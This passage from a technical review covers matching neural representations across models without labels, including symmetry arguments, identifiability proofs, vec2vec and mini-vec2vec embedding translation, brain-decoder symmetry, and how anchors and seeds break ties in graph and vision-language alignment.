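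Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that such codes are equally good for any task that respects the symmetry, provided the readout rotates with the code. φ can matter when a task treats some directions differently, such as telling upright images from tilted ones. The similarity also varies less as more neurons with the same broad tuning cover the circle. It varies by 0.5 with four neurons, 0.10 with eight and 0.025 with sixteen. Narrower tuning keeps the variation large, and training can too. Noisy updates sometimes aligned 15 neurons into four directions, and a penalty on activity sometimes silenced all but four neurons.

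They then trained 1,000 autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct their input, on 180 rotated versions of one handwritten Japanese character. The hidden neurons learned to respond to particular ranges of angles, and the overall offset of these ranges differed between networks. Among the networks with 15 active neurons, the similarity between two images 25 degrees apart correlated strongly with the size of this offset (r = 0.76), but the reconstruction error did not (r = 0.03). Pairs of networks with larger differences in offset scored lower on centred kernel alignment, a standard measure of agreement between similarity matrices (r = −0.91). The experiment shows that the effect survives training, but not how large it is in general-purpose models, because these networks learned only rotations of one character.

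### How far the geometry can vary

A network's parameters allow more freedom than the symmetries of its stimuli. In a linear network with one hidden layer, the output is W₂W₁x, so multiplying W₁ by any invertible matrix and W₂ by its inverse leaves the function unchanged. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, used this freedom to arrange the hidden representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant, although the task was to place the items in a hierarchy.

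They also found that efficiency can remove much of the freedom. All solutions with the smallest combined size of hidden activations and readout weights have the same stimulus similarities, which reflect the hierarchy. Their hidden activations can still differ by a rotation or reflection, so selecting an efficient solution determines the geometry but not the features.

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. It shows that a broad class of parameter changes that preserve the network's function affects the hidden layer only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features. For example, if a neuron outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise, doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones quadruples its contribution to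 every stimulus similarity without changing the network's output. A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero also contributes to the similarities without affecting the output.

The range of possible geometries grows with the number of neurons until it reaches a limit that does not depend on the function. If the number of test stimuli exceeds the number of input dimensions by at most one, and the stimuli are in general position, the correlation with any reference geometry can be made almost 1 or almost −1. For ten stimuli, 44 neurons beyond the minimum are enough. Networks with these extreme correlations exist, but training may rarely produce them. As in the linear case, choosing the smallest total weights can restore a unique geometry, under conditions that Theiss and colleagues verified for six small networks that compute exclusive-or.

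These changes affect feature matching less than they affect stimulus similarity. Rescaling or copying a neuron changes the geometry, but the rescaled neuron or copy still correlates perfectly with the original. Theiss and colleagues prove, for several types of nonlinearity, that every feature of a smallest version of the network also appears, up to scale, in all larger versions related to it by these changes. A researcher who compares activations directly could therefore find matching features in two networks whose stimulus similarities differ.

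### When two models must agree up to a linear map

This freedom is limited in the last layer of many models. Language models and classifiers usually give each possible output y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where f(x) is the representation of the input and g(y) is a vector for the output. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proved that, under a condition called diversity, two such models with the same probabilities have the same representations up to an invertible linear map.

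The proof compares each output with a reference output y₀. The logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)). If f has M dimensions, choose M other outputs and put the differences g(y) − g(y₀) into the columns of a matrix L. Do the same for the second model, with representation f′ and matrix L′. Equal probabilities then imply

$$L^\top f(x)=L'^\top f'(x),\qquad\text{so}\qquad f(x)=(L^\top)^{-1}L'^\top f'(x)$$

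Diversity means that the differences point in enough independent directions for L to be invertible. The corresponding condition on the inputs makes the whole map invertible. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that language models can satisfy diversity easily because they have far more possible tokens than dimensions.

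*All or None* (2024) gives an example without diversity, in which three tokens have the output vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first coordinate of f(x) adds the same amount to all three scores, so it cancels when the model converts the scores to probabilities. Distorting that coordinate in any nonlinear way therefore leaves every prediction unchanged.

Equal probabilities are also a demanding condition, because nearly equal probabilities don't guarantee similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of models whose predictions became almost identical, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much distributions differ) of 0.0001, while the linear agreement between their representations stayed near zero. Two trained image classifiers with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 placed some classes in a different order around a two-dimensional space. Trucks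 lay between cars and ships in one model, and between cars and horses in the other. In a separate experiment on artificial data, wider networks agreed more closely.

An invertible linear map can stretch the space as well as rotate it, so this theorem doesn't determine distances or feature directions. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger result for earlier layers. If two networks compute the same outputs and the layers after their representations nearly preserve distances, the representations are nearly the same up to a rotation, reflection and shift.

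They compared separately trained copies of the same model by fitting different kinds of maps between them. For Pythia-160M, the average error, relative to the overall spread of the representation, was 0.219 when the map could only reorder the axes, 0.150 when it could rotate them and 0.131 when it could be any linear map. For the image classifier ResNet-18, the errors were 0.382, 0.206 and 0.175. Some improvement is expected because a rotation has many more adjustable numbers than a reordering, but the large gap fits the theory. Getting from a rotation to individual features requires a further assumption, such as that the features are statistically independent or sparse (see *Breaking ties with sparsity*).

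## Matching experiments without labels

Researchers can test directly whether real geometries are asymmetric enough to match. They take two systems whose true matching they know, match the items using only the similarities within each system, and count the correct pairs. High accuracy counts against premise 3, the claim that real feature geometries have exact symmetries or near-symmetries within the noise. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because matching can fail for reasons unrelated to symmetry.

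### Three causes of failure

Comparing the score of the true matching with the score of the matching that the solver returned separates the main causes.

| Cause of the error | Score of the true matching | In the animal example |
|---|---|---|
| A true tie | Equal to the returned one | Swapping mouse and vole scores 0, and so does the true matching |
| A near-tie lost in noise | Worse than the returned one | Two distances are off by one unit, so the swap scores 0 and the true matching 4 |
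| A solver that missed the optimum | Better than the returned one | The solver swaps fox and owl, which scores 44, while the true matching scores 0 |

In measured data, independent errors in the two systems break an exact tie at random, so it can look like a near-tie. Repeating the match with fresh data helps to distinguish the two. If the true matching scores best no more often than the alternatives, the cause is probably a tie. If the same wrong matching scores best every time, the two systems arrange the items differently, and more data will not help.

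If a system matches well with one partner, a symmetry that moves most of its items cannot explain why the system fails to match another, because the same symmetry would have caused ties in the first match too.

### Text, images and sounds

Roads and Love used three systems of concepts from separate sources. The text system was a published set of word vectors, trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. They trained the image and audio systems with the same method, using labels for the objects that appear together in about 9 million photographs and the sounds that occur together in about 2 million ten-second clips. The text and image systems shared 434 concepts, the text and audio systems 332, and the image and audio systems 71.

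They scored up to 10,000 random mappings at each level of accuracy, such as three concepts wrong, but did not search for the best mapping. They then measured the correlation between score and accuracy. For text and images, it was 0.16 with 10 concepts, 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300.

These figures show that more accurate mappings score higher on average, which is a much weaker result than the true mapping scoring highest. Schnaus and colleagues found the same steady relationship when they shuffled more and more of the pairs between vision and language models. It appeared even when they replaced the vision model with an untrained network or raw pixel values, neither of which anyone would expect to support an exact match.

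Random sampling also misses the best competing matchings. For two unrelated sets of 100 items with independent similarities, the best of 10,000 random matchings would have a correlation of about 0.05, while a search of all matchings could reach 0.37.

Even so, Roads and Love found wrong mappings that scored higher than the true one. Their measure, alignment strength, is 1 when no incorrect mapping in the sample scores higher than the true one and 0 when all of them do. Between text and images, it averaged 0.945 over 50 random sets of 59 concepts, with a standard deviation of 0.002. Some wrong mapping therefore outscored the true one in every set, so a solver that always found the highest-scoring mapping would have been wrong each time.

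Many of the errors would probably have been small. Roads and Love swapped pairs of concepts drawn from birds, fruits and musical instruments. Swapping two from the same group, such as pear and apple, lowered the score by 0.16% on average, while swapping two from different groups, such as pear and violin, lowered it by 1.31%. Because these are averages, some individual swaps within a group may well have raised the score. Swaps within a group, like mouse and vole, are the natural near-symmetries of such a system.

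Adding a third system helped most when there were few concepts. With 10 concepts, matching text, images and audio together raised the alignment strength from 0.50 to 0.61, but with 59 it rose only from 0.945 to 0.954. In another test, adding noise to the image system lowered the strength from about 0.99 to 0.85, and using four noisy versions together raised it to about 0.95. This is expected if the problem was noise, since independent errors partly cancel.

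The choice of concepts matters too. Among sets of 10, the words that children learn earliest had an average strength of 0.65, compared with 0.53 for random words. Roads and Love suggest that these words may be easier to learn because their relations to each other are more distinctive.

One limitation is that the image and audio systems learned about objects and sounds that people or machines had already named. Roads and Love repeated the analysis with a network that learned from pixels alone and still found a relatively high alignment strength with text.

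### High correlation without the right partners

Given the size of a set, the threshold theorem for independent similarities gives the correlation above which the best-scoring matching should be the true one (see *Near-symmetries and noise*). This threshold is 0.24 for the 434 text–image concepts and 0.26 for the 332 text–audio concepts. Roads and Love plot the true mapping's correlation without stating its value. The last label on the text–audio axis is 0.1, so the text–audio correlation is probably below 0.2, and therefore below the threshold. The plot does not show whether the text–image correlation is above its threshold.

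The threshold is only a rough guide because real similarities depend on each other, and an experiment on emotions shows how far off it can be. In *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips*, Asanuma, Koide-Majima and colleagues (2025) used ratings of 550 short videos on 80 emotions. They split the human ratings into two groups, calculated the similarities between videos within each group, and matched the groups with a Gromov-Wasserstein solver that had no access to the video labels. They also compared people with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that was given the videos and estimated the emotions viewers would feel.

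| Comparison | Correlation of similarities | Right video | Right category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human groups | 0.859 | 16.4% | 66.2% |
| Humans and Gemini | 0.558 | 2.4% | 50.5% |
| Shuffled human ratings | about 0 | 1.0–1.2% | 17–19% |

For 550 items the threshold is 0.21, so both correlations are far above it. If the similarities had been independent, nearly every video should have found its partner. Instead, most videos went to a different video, though usually one from the same category. (The categories were ten clusters of videos that evoked similar emotions.)

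Even the 16.4% relies on a lenient criterion, which counted a video as matched if the coupling gave any weight to the right partner. With shuffled ratings, the match rate was about six times the 1 in 550 expected by chance from a one-to-one matching, which suggests that the couplings typically split each video among several partners.

Restricting the matching to the 100 videos on which Gemini agreed best with people helped only a little. The similarities correlated at 0.938, but only 17.0% of the videos were matched to the right partner, compared with about 5% for shuffled ratings.

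The high accuracy for categories is consistent with nearly equal scores for matchings that swap videos evoking almost the same feelings. But Gromov-Wasserstein solvers can also stop at a poor local optimum, which would produce much the same matching rates. Comparing the score of the true matching with that of the coupling the solver found would show which explanation is correct.

### Ten classes, every matching checked

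Schnaus and colleagues removed the doubt about the solver by using sets small enough to check every matching. They studied more than 30 vision models and 27 language models. Each item was a class of objects, such as cats or trucks. They represented each class by the average embedding of its photographs in the vision model, and by the average embedding of several phrases that named it in the language model. They then calculated the Gromov-Wasserstein cost of all 3,628,800 matchings.

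They used two image collections with the same ten classes: CIFAR-10, which has tiny images, and CINIC-10, for which they used larger ones. Most pairs of models exceeded the 10% accuracy expected by chance. The table shows the accuracy of the best-scoring matching for three vision models and two language models, based on MPNet and RoBERTa. Each figure is the average of 20 runs, each with a random half of the images, followed by the standard deviation.

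| Vision model | CIFAR-10, MPNet | CIFAR-10, RoBERTa | CINIC-10, MPNet | CINIC-10, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 20.5 ± 6.0% | 47.0 ± 7.3% | 50.0 ± 0.0% | 80.0 ± 0.0% |
| DeiT | 28.5 ± 3.7% | 59.0 ± 3.1% | 10.0 ± 0.0% | 40.0 ± 0.0% |
| DINOv2 | 69.5 ± 24.2% | 100.0 ± 0.0% | 79.0 ± 3.1% | 100.0 ± 0.0% |

Blind matching between DINOv2, which was trained on images without labels, and RoBERTa was perfect on both collections. In the other ten combinations, the matching that minimized the objective was at least partly wrong, so a better solver could not have helped.

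The standard deviations hint at the cause. With DINOv2 and MPNet on CIFAR-10, accuracy varied widely with the choice of photographs, as expected when the best matchings score almost equally and sampling noise can change which one wins. With DeiT and MPNet on CINIC-10, the optimal matching got exactly one class right in all 20 runs. The two models probably arrange these classes differently, so more photographs would probably not change that result.

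That case also shows that a lower cost does not always mean a better match. The optimal matching had a cost of 0.27 and an accuracy of 10%. A simpler solver, which used a linear approximation to a different similarity measure, returned matchings with a cost of 0.30 and an average accuracy of 68%.

Elsewhere in the same experiment, the solver clearly caused the errors. For DINOv2 and RoBERTa on CIFAR-10, the true matching is the optimum, but a Gromov-Wasserstein solver with an entropy penalty found only 33.5% of the pairs, and another standard solver found 38.0%. Neither reached the optimum in any of the 20 runs. A researcher who had used only these solvers might have concluded that the two geometries were too ambiguous to match.

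Schnaus and colleagues mention symmetry as a possible obstacle. Since they scored every matching, a list of the runners-up would show how serious it is. If they mostly swap similar classes, such as cats and dogs, the difficulty comes from near-symmetries. If they mix up many dissimilar classes, the two geometries disagree.

### Larger sets of chosen classes

Checking every matching soon becomes impossible as the number of classes grows. Schnaus and colleagues therefore adapted a solver that can often prove its answer is optimal. For each possible pair, such as "cat" with image class 7, the solver fixes that pair and calculates the minimum cost of matching everything else, which is an easy linear problem. It then combines these minimum costs into a lower bound on the cost of any matching, redistributes the leftover costs and repeats the process to raise the bound. If the solver finds a matching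 whose cost equals the bound, that matching is optimal.

In a comparison on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the solver proved its matchings optimal for sets of up to 40 classes. With all 100, a large gap remained between the bound and the best matching it found. The running time grows as the fifth power of the number of classes, so matching much larger sets would be impractical.

To measure accuracy on these larger sets, Schnaus and colleagues used the true matching to select the classes. For each size, they chose the ten subsets of CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-100 whose similarities agreed best between vision and language. Accuracy was high for small subsets and fell as the subsets grew, though many with fewer than 40 classes still matched well. The experiment shows that some groups of classes can be matched without labels, but not how often this is possible for a typical group. A researcher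 with no known pairs could not select the subsets this way.

This selection also explains an apparent conflict with Roads and Love, whose results improved as they added concepts. They drew their concepts at random, so each new one added information about the rest. An experiment that starts with the best-aligned classes can only add classes on which the models agree less. Above 40 classes, failure to find the optimum may also have contributed to the fall in accuracy.

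Schnaus and colleagues also tried matching without knowing the image classes. They used an algorithm to sort the CIFAR-10 photographs into ten clusters, then matched the clusters to the ten class names. The best combination labelled 51.1% of the photographs correctly. DeiT and RoBERTa labelled 45.4% correctly and would have reached 84.6% if each cluster had received its proper name, so wrong matches lowered accuracy far more than imperfect clusters did.

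### Translating between text models

The most successful blind matching so far is between text embedding models, which turn a passage of text into a vector. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, which learns to translate vectors from one model's space into another's. It trains on a million passages for each model. Both sets come from the same collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers, but they have no passages in common.

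The method trains two translators, one in each direction, which pass through a shared intermediate space. Four goals guide the training:

- Separate networks, called discriminators, should be unable to distinguish translated vectors from real ones.
- A vector translated into the other space and back should return to where it started.
- A vector that passes through the intermediate space and back into its own should also stay the same.
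- The inner products between passages should survive translation.

The translators could meet all of these goals despite an error caused by an exact symmetry. If a rotation left the target model's distribution of vectors unchanged, a translator that also applied this rotation would still produce realistic vectors with the right inner products, and the reverse translator could undo it. The translators can find the right partners consistently only if the distribution has no such symmetry.

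Jha and colleagues tested vec2vec by translating the embeddings of new passages and measuring how often the nearest of 8,192 candidate vectors was the right one (top-1 accuracy). They also recorded the average rank of the right candidate, which is 1 for a perfect translator and about 4,096 for a random one.

Three of the five main models, GTE, E5 and Stella, derive from BERT. Their spaces are so similar that the vectors give a top-1 accuracy of 0.99 or 1.00 without any translation, so these pairs are a weak test of blind matching. For pairs with different origins, untranslated vectors give an accuracy of 0.00, while vec2vec reached between 0.82 and 1.00, with average ranks between 1.02 and 2.88.

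For comparison, Jha and colleagues ran several optimal transport solvers, including Gromov-Wasserstein, and kept the best result for each pair of models. The solvers had an easier task than vec2vec because both sets contained the same passages. On pairs with different origins, they still had a top-1 accuracy of 0.00 and average ranks between 2,664 and 3,888. A tie cannot explain this, because vec2vec found the right partners for the same models. The solvers most likely failed because the search is very hard with 8,192 items.

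vec2vec has trouble with its own search too. In a test with 15 random starts, only 3 runs reached an accuracy of 0.80 within the time allowed for a pair with different origins, compared with 14 for a pair with the same origin. The main results come from the best of several starts. Removing the inner-product goal, the round-trip goal or the discriminators in the intermediate space lowered the accuracy from GTE to GTR, a model with a different origin, from 0.91 to 0.00.

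### A simpler search

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaced this training with a sequence of simple steps. The method sorts each model's vectors into 20 clusters and matches the cluster centres by the similarities among them in each space, which is a small quadratic assignment problem. It repeats this 30 times with new clusters. It then lists each passage's similarities to all the matched centres, and pairs the passage with the average vector of the 50 passages in the other space that have the most similar lists. It calculates a rotation from these rough pairs, then improves it by pairing the passages again and recalculating.

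Individual cluster matchings are often wrong, but the correct ones agree with each other, while the errors vary. If the symmetry had been exact, the 30 runs would have split among the tied matchings, and combining them would have mixed those matchings together.

| From → to | Best optimal transport solver | vec2vec | mini-vec2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite → GTR | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| GTE → GTR | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
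| GTR → E5 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| E5 → GTR | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.96 |

Dar reports top-1 accuracies between 0.96 and 1.00 over all 20 combinations of the five models. Mini-vec2vec used about 26,000 passages per model and took less than ten minutes on a CPU, whereas vec2vec took between one and seven days on a GPU. Since mini-vec2vec did well on the pairs where vec2vec did worst, vec2vec's weaker results there came from its search, not from ambiguity in the geometry.

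For the pair GTR and GTE, the method still often settled on a worse solution when it used 20 clusters, with an accuracy of about 0.90 and an average rank between 5 and 10. This happened less often with 30 clusters. Because changing the search was enough to improve the result, this also looks like a solver failure.

Together, the two methods provide the best evidence against premise 3. The two models saw different passages, so the methods could not have relied on chance irregularities in a shared sample. No method could have found the rotation if the models' vectors had been spread evenly in all directions, so the two distributions must be uneven in the same way. This agrees with the proof by Syrota and colleagues that exact symmetry is the exception for smooth distributions. But the evidence covers only models of the same kind on text from the same source, and it concerns whole passages,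 not individual features (see *Rotations leave feature directions open*).

### Where the translations fail

The results were much worse with CLIP, a model trained on images and captions together. Top-1 accuracy was between 0.00 and 0.35 when translating text vectors into CLIP's space, and between 0.00 and 0.72 when translating out of it. Translation between GTE and CLIP failed in both directions. Yet GTE matched other text models well, and CLIP vectors translated into Granite's space with an accuracy of 0.72. Neither GTE nor CLIP can therefore have an exact symmetry that moves most passages, so the failure must come from differences between the two geometries or from the search.

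To find out which, one could train a translator on known pairs and measure how well it satisfies vec2vec's unpaired objectives. If it did better than the blind translator, the blind search would have missed a better solution. Dar's results cover only the five text models, so they don't settle the question for CLIP.

Jha and colleagues also used the translator from Granite to CLIP to search for images by caption. The right image was among the first 16 of 5,000 results 23% of the time, compared with 75% for CLIP's own text vectors and 0.3% for chance. The translator had trained only on text, so blind translation preserves some of the link between text and images.

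Matching is harder when the items are more alike, as a test on medical records shows. The translator from GTR to E5 had an accuracy of 0.84 on the original kind of text but only 0.01 on 8,192 patient records, with an average rank of 1,414. The average cosine similarity between a translated vector and its target barely changed, from 0.83 to 0.82. But patient records lie much closer together. For E5, even a nearly random blend of records had an average similarity of 0.93 to the right one, compared with 0.83 for the original text. A translation error that is harmless among varied passages can therefore be too large for matching patient records.

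Random passages about different subjects rarely have close neighbours, so a matching accuracy near 1 on them doesn't show that the method could separate near-duplicate features in a dictionary. To test that, researchers would need to deliberately include close neighbours among the candidates.

### Decoding movements from the brain

Neuroscientists have used blind matching to translate brain activity into movement. A decoder for a brain implant usually learns from neural recordings paired with the movements made at the same moments. Eva Dyer's team developed a method that doesn't need these pairs. Scientific American's *Cracking the Brain’s Enigma Code* compares it to breaking a cipher by knowing which patterns are common in the language. Three macaques moved an arm or wrist to guide a cursor to targets on a screen, while electrodes recorded about 100 neurons in each animal's motor cortex.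 The team then looked for a linear map that would turn the neural activity into movements with the same overall distribution as typical movements, which could even come from a different animal.

The method can work only if the set of movements is asymmetric. Suppose the animal reaches equally often, and in the same way, towards eight targets evenly spaced around a circle. Rotating every movement by 45 degrees leaves the distribution of movements unchanged, and so does reflecting the circle. Sixteen decoders then fit equally well, however many recordings are made, and 15 of them send the cursor the wrong way for most or all targets.

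Leaving out targets can break the symmetry, but leaving out one or two is not enough. If one is missing, a reflection through the gap still preserves the set. If two are missing, some reflection always exchanges the two gaps. Leaving out three can work if the spaces between them are all different, as with targets 1, 2 and 4. Making some reaches more frequent or faster than others can also break the symmetry. An experimenter can arrange this in advance, but someone comparing two trained networks has to work with whatever asymmetry the networks' features already have.

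## Breaking ties with known pairs

A researcher who can't change the two systems may still know a few correct pairs. In the animal example, if someone looks at the photographs behind P and sees mice, the tie is broken, because P is the mouse and R must be the vole. A pair known from evidence other than similarity is an anchor.

### How many anchors a symmetry needs

An anchor leaves only the automorphisms that keep the anchored item in place, so it divides the number of tied matchings by the size of that item's orbit. Anchoring the mouse, whose orbit has size 2, reduces the two tied matchings to one. Anchoring the fox leaves mouse and vole as ambiguous as before, because no automorphism moves the fox and its orbit has size 1. An anchor on an item that no automorphism moves doesn't break any ties, even if the researcher is certain of the pair.

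A set of items is a base of a symmetry group if the identity is the only symmetry in the group that leaves every item in the set in place. The size of the smallest base is the fewest anchors that can make the match unique.

| Structure | Tied matchings as anchors are added | Anchors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ring of seven | 14, 2, 1 | 2 |
| Five equidistant items | 120, 24, 6, 2, 1 | 4 (n − 1 for n items) |
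| Evenly branching hierarchy with eight leaves | 128, 16, 4, 2, 1 | 4 |
| k separate interchangeable pairs | 2<sup>k</sup>, then half as many each time | k, one per pair |

On the weekday ring, anchoring any two different days is enough to determine the matching. The only reflection that keeps Monday in place moves all six other days, so anchoring any one of them as well rules it out. On a ring of twelve months, two anchors are not always enough. The reflection that keeps January in place also keeps July in place, so anchoring both leaves the same two matchings as anchoring January alone.

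The number of tied correspondences is a poor guide to the number of anchors needed to choose between them. A ring of 512 items has 1,024 automorphisms, and so does a set of a thousand items with ten interchangeable pairs. The ring needs only two anchors, while the set needs ten, one in each pair. Anchoring a random half of the thousand items would resolve all ten pairs only about 6% of the time.

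Breaking a continuous symmetry can also take many anchors. If a cloud of points in d dimensions looks the same after every rotation and reflection, fixing the map onto a copy takes d anchors in independent directions. After k such anchors, the remaining d − k dimensions can still rotate. In a space of 768 dimensions, twenty anchors leave 748 dimensions undetermined. A few pairs can therefore align two real models only if the uneven spread of the other points determines the rest of the map.

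### Anchors as coordinates

Anchors also make the matching easier to compute. Let A be the set of anchored items and a′ the known partner of anchor a. With i and j running over the remaining items, the score becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi)=\text{constant}+2\sum_{i}\sum_{a\in A}\left(D_{ia}-D'_{\pi(i)a'}\right)^2+\sum_{i,j}\left(D_{ij}-D'_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\right)^2$$

The sum over anchors depends on where each item goes separately, so this part of the problem is linear and easy to solve. The last sum is still quadratic. In their 2026 work on vision and language models, Schnaus and colleagues prove that known pairs also add a linear term for centred kernel alignment.

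Dropping the quadratic sum gives a method based on relative representations, which Moschella and colleagues introduced in 2023. A relative representation describes each item by a list of its similarities to the anchors. These lists are directly comparable across systems, even if one system's space is a rotated copy of the other's.

If Monday and Tuesday are the anchors on the weekday ring, each remaining day has a list of its steps to Monday and to Tuesday: (2, 1) for Wednesday, (3, 2) for Thursday, (3, 3) for Friday, (2, 3) for Saturday and (1, 2) for Sunday. All five lists differ, so each day can be matched to its counterpart. With Monday as the only anchor, Tuesday and Sunday would both have the list (1).

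Comparing only similarities to anchors can discard useful information. For example, the Frucht graph has no symmetry, so in principle it needs no anchors, but this method would still need several to tell its twelve nodes apart.

### One seed in ABSURDIST

*Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems* (Goldstone and Rogosky, 2002) is an early test, from psychology, of how internal relations and outside hints work together. Goldstone and Rogosky wanted to answer the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that similarity can't explain how two people with different beliefs share a concept. They built a small neural network, ABSURDIST, that takes the distances within two systems and returns a matching.

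The network has one unit for every possible pair of items, such as owl–Q. The unit's activation runs from 0 (no match) to 1 (match) and starts at a random value near 0.5. At each step, two influences change it:

- Other pairs support it if the distances agree. In the animal example, fox–S supports owl–Q fully, because fox and owl are at distance 4 and so are S and Q. It gives owl–P much less support, because S and P are at distance 6. The support falls exponentially with the difference in distance, and the network multiplies it by the current activation of fox–S.
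- Competing pairs inhibit it. Owl–P and fox–Q both count against owl–Q, because each item should have only one partner.

The activation rises towards 1 if support outweighs inhibition and falls towards 0 otherwise. After 4,000 steps, the network accepts every pair whose activation is above 0.55. When two matchings tie exactly, as with mouse and vole, only the random starting values could favour one over the other.

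To test ABSURDIST, Goldstone and Rogosky scattered points at random over a square 1,000 units wide, copied them and added noise to the copies. They ran 1,000 tests for each combination of noise and system size. With 0.3% noise, ABSURDIST matched every item correctly in fewer than half of the tests with three items, but in 74% with five and 92% with fifteen. Larger systems have more possible errors, but each item also has more distances that identify it.

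More noise removed this advantage. At 0.6% noise, the network matched all the items in 23% of the tests with three items and 17% of those with fifteen. The 17% is still far above chance, which is about 1 in 1.3 trillion. At 0.3% noise, the network usually found either all the pairs or none.

In the seeding test, the noise was 0.6% and one correct pair started at an activation of 1 instead of 0.5. Without this seed, the network found 31% of the pairs in systems of fifteen items. If the seed had fixed only its own pair, accuracy would have risen to at most (0.31 × 14 + 1)/15, or 35.6%. The actual accuracy was well above that, and the extra benefit generally grew with system size.

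The influence of one seed spreads because each pair's support depends on the activation of the others. A seed that starts at 1 gives every pair whose distances agree with it twice as much support as an unseeded pair would, and it inhibits the pairs that compete with it. As the supported pairs become more active, they support further pairs.

This test shows that a seed helps the search, not that it breaks a tie. Fifteen random points have no symmetry, and the closest two are typically about 50 units apart, while noise of 0.6% moves each coordinate by about 6 units. The distances should therefore nearly always be enough to identify the true matching. ABSURDIST often missed it because its support almost vanishes when two distances differ by more than a few units.

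Goldstone and Rogosky also tried a weaker form of outside evidence, letting the network compare items' positions directly across the two systems. With ten items, internal distances alone worked better than positions alone, but an equal mix of the two worked best. In *Connecting concepts to the world and each other* (2005), Goldstone, Feng and Rogosky later applied the network to tasks such as dictionary translation and object recognition.

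### Seeds in noisy graphs

Research on graphs gives more exact answers about how many anchors are enough. In the parent-graph model from *Near-symmetries and noise*, the researcher now also knows the partners of some nodes, called seeds. *Exact recovery for seeded graph matching* (Fraiman and Nisenzon, 2026) analyses a simple method that counts the seeds linked to both nodes in each possible pair of remaining nodes. The method then picks the matching with the highest total count.

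A few seeds can be enough to match dense graphs. *Seeded graph matching for correlated Erdős-Rényi graphs* (2013) proves that if the link probability and the correlation between the graphs stay fixed, an efficient method needs only a number of seeds proportional to the logarithm of the number of remaining nodes. Sparse graphs need more because most seeds have no link to a given node. *Seeded Graph Matching via Large Neighborhood Statistics* (2018) gives a fast algorithm for sparse graphs in which the number of seeds needed is a small power of n, the number of nodes.

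Noise increases the number of seeds needed. In the counting method, the right partner's average lead over a wrong one grows in proportion to both the correlation and the number of seeds, while random variation grows with the square root of the number of seeds. If the correlation halves, it therefore takes about four times as many seeds to match equally reliably. The landmarks used to tell L from R in *Near-symmetries and noise* were also anchors, and the number needed rose even faster as the gap between L and R shrank.

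Seeds don't always reduce how much shared structure matching requires. The 2018 paper shows that in sparse graphs the average number of shared links per node must exceed log n, just as it must without seeds, unless the seeds include almost every node. The obstacle is again the interchangeable nodes with no shared links. Seeds elsewhere don't help identify them, so all but one of them would need to be seeds.

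Fraiman and Nisenzon calculate what happens when almost every node is a seed. Suppose the parent graph has λ log n links per node on average, each observed graph keeps a share s of them, and only n<sup>1−α</sup> nodes are still unmatched. A node then has no shared links with probability of about n<sup>−λs²</sup>. The expected number of such nodes among the unmatched ones is n<sup>1−α−λs²</sup>, which tends to zero if

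$$\lambda s^2>1-\alpha$$

Exact recovery is provably possible above this threshold and provably impossible below it. The table applies the formula to 10,000 nodes with λ = 1, or about nine links per node in the parent graph. The figures are rough because the theorem is about very large graphs.

| Share of links each graph keeps | Most nodes that can remain unmatched | Seeds needed |
|---|---|---|
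| 0.9 | about 1,740 | about 8,260 |
| 0.7 | about 90 | about 9,910 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 9,990 |

Some algorithms start from a few seeds and extend the matching step by step, much as activation spreads in ABSURDIST. Cullina and Kiyavash describe earlier work that found a sharp threshold for the number of seeds one such algorithm needs to ensure it matches every node.

### Vision and language models with few pairs

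For vision and language models, an anchor is usually a photograph with its caption. Schnaus and colleagues tested how much such pairs help GeoWarP, their method for aligning models without known pairs. Like mini-vec2vec, GeoWarP first matches cluster centres and then refines a rotation. When known pairs are available, it uses them in both stages, and in the rotation step it gives them the same total weight as the pairs it has guessed.

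Schnaus and colleagues aligned the vision model DINOv2 with the language model Qwen3-8B, using up to 1,000 captioned photographs. They measured error as the average fraction of candidates that rank ahead of the right one, which is 0 for a perfect match and 0.5 for a random one. With up to 20 known pairs, GeoWarP's error was 14 to 28 times lower than that of the best competing method. With 100 pairs it was 3.2 times lower, and with 1,000 pairs a rotation fitted to the pairs alone was almost as accurate as GeoWarP. Most competing methods needed between 100 and 500 pairs to match GeoWarP's accuracy with none.

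This is expected from counting dimensions, since a few pairs can't determine the rotation on their own but can correct a rough solution already obtained from the geometry.

*SOTAlign* (Roschmann, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) used more pairs and a different procedure. It fitted a linear map to the known pairs, then trained the final alignment on up to a million unpaired images and a million unpaired texts, keeping it close to the relations given by that map. The method needed about a quarter as many pairs as a baseline trained only on pairs. With 10,000 pairs, it ranked the right caption first for 34.1% of photographs, compared with 27.4% for the baseline. With only 100 pairs, both methods failed.

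GeoWarP can work with no pairs, so SOTAlign's failure with 100 pairs doesn't show that 100 are too few in general. SOTAlign probably fails because its first map comes from the pairs alone, and its unpaired data can only refine that map. The tests also differ in difficulty, since ranking the right caption first is much harder than ranking it near the top.

Other models can sometimes replace anchors. Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, gave the same images to seven vision models and the same texts to three language models, but used no image-text pairs. They combined the vision models into one space and the language models into another, then aligned the two spaces once. Aligning each of the 21 vision-language model combinations separately failed (error above 0.05) in 68 of 105 runs. The combined method had no failures, and its average error was 0.0099, compared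 with 0.1457 for separate alignment. For DINOv2 and Qwen3, it did as well without pairs as a rotation fitted to between 200 and 500 pairs.

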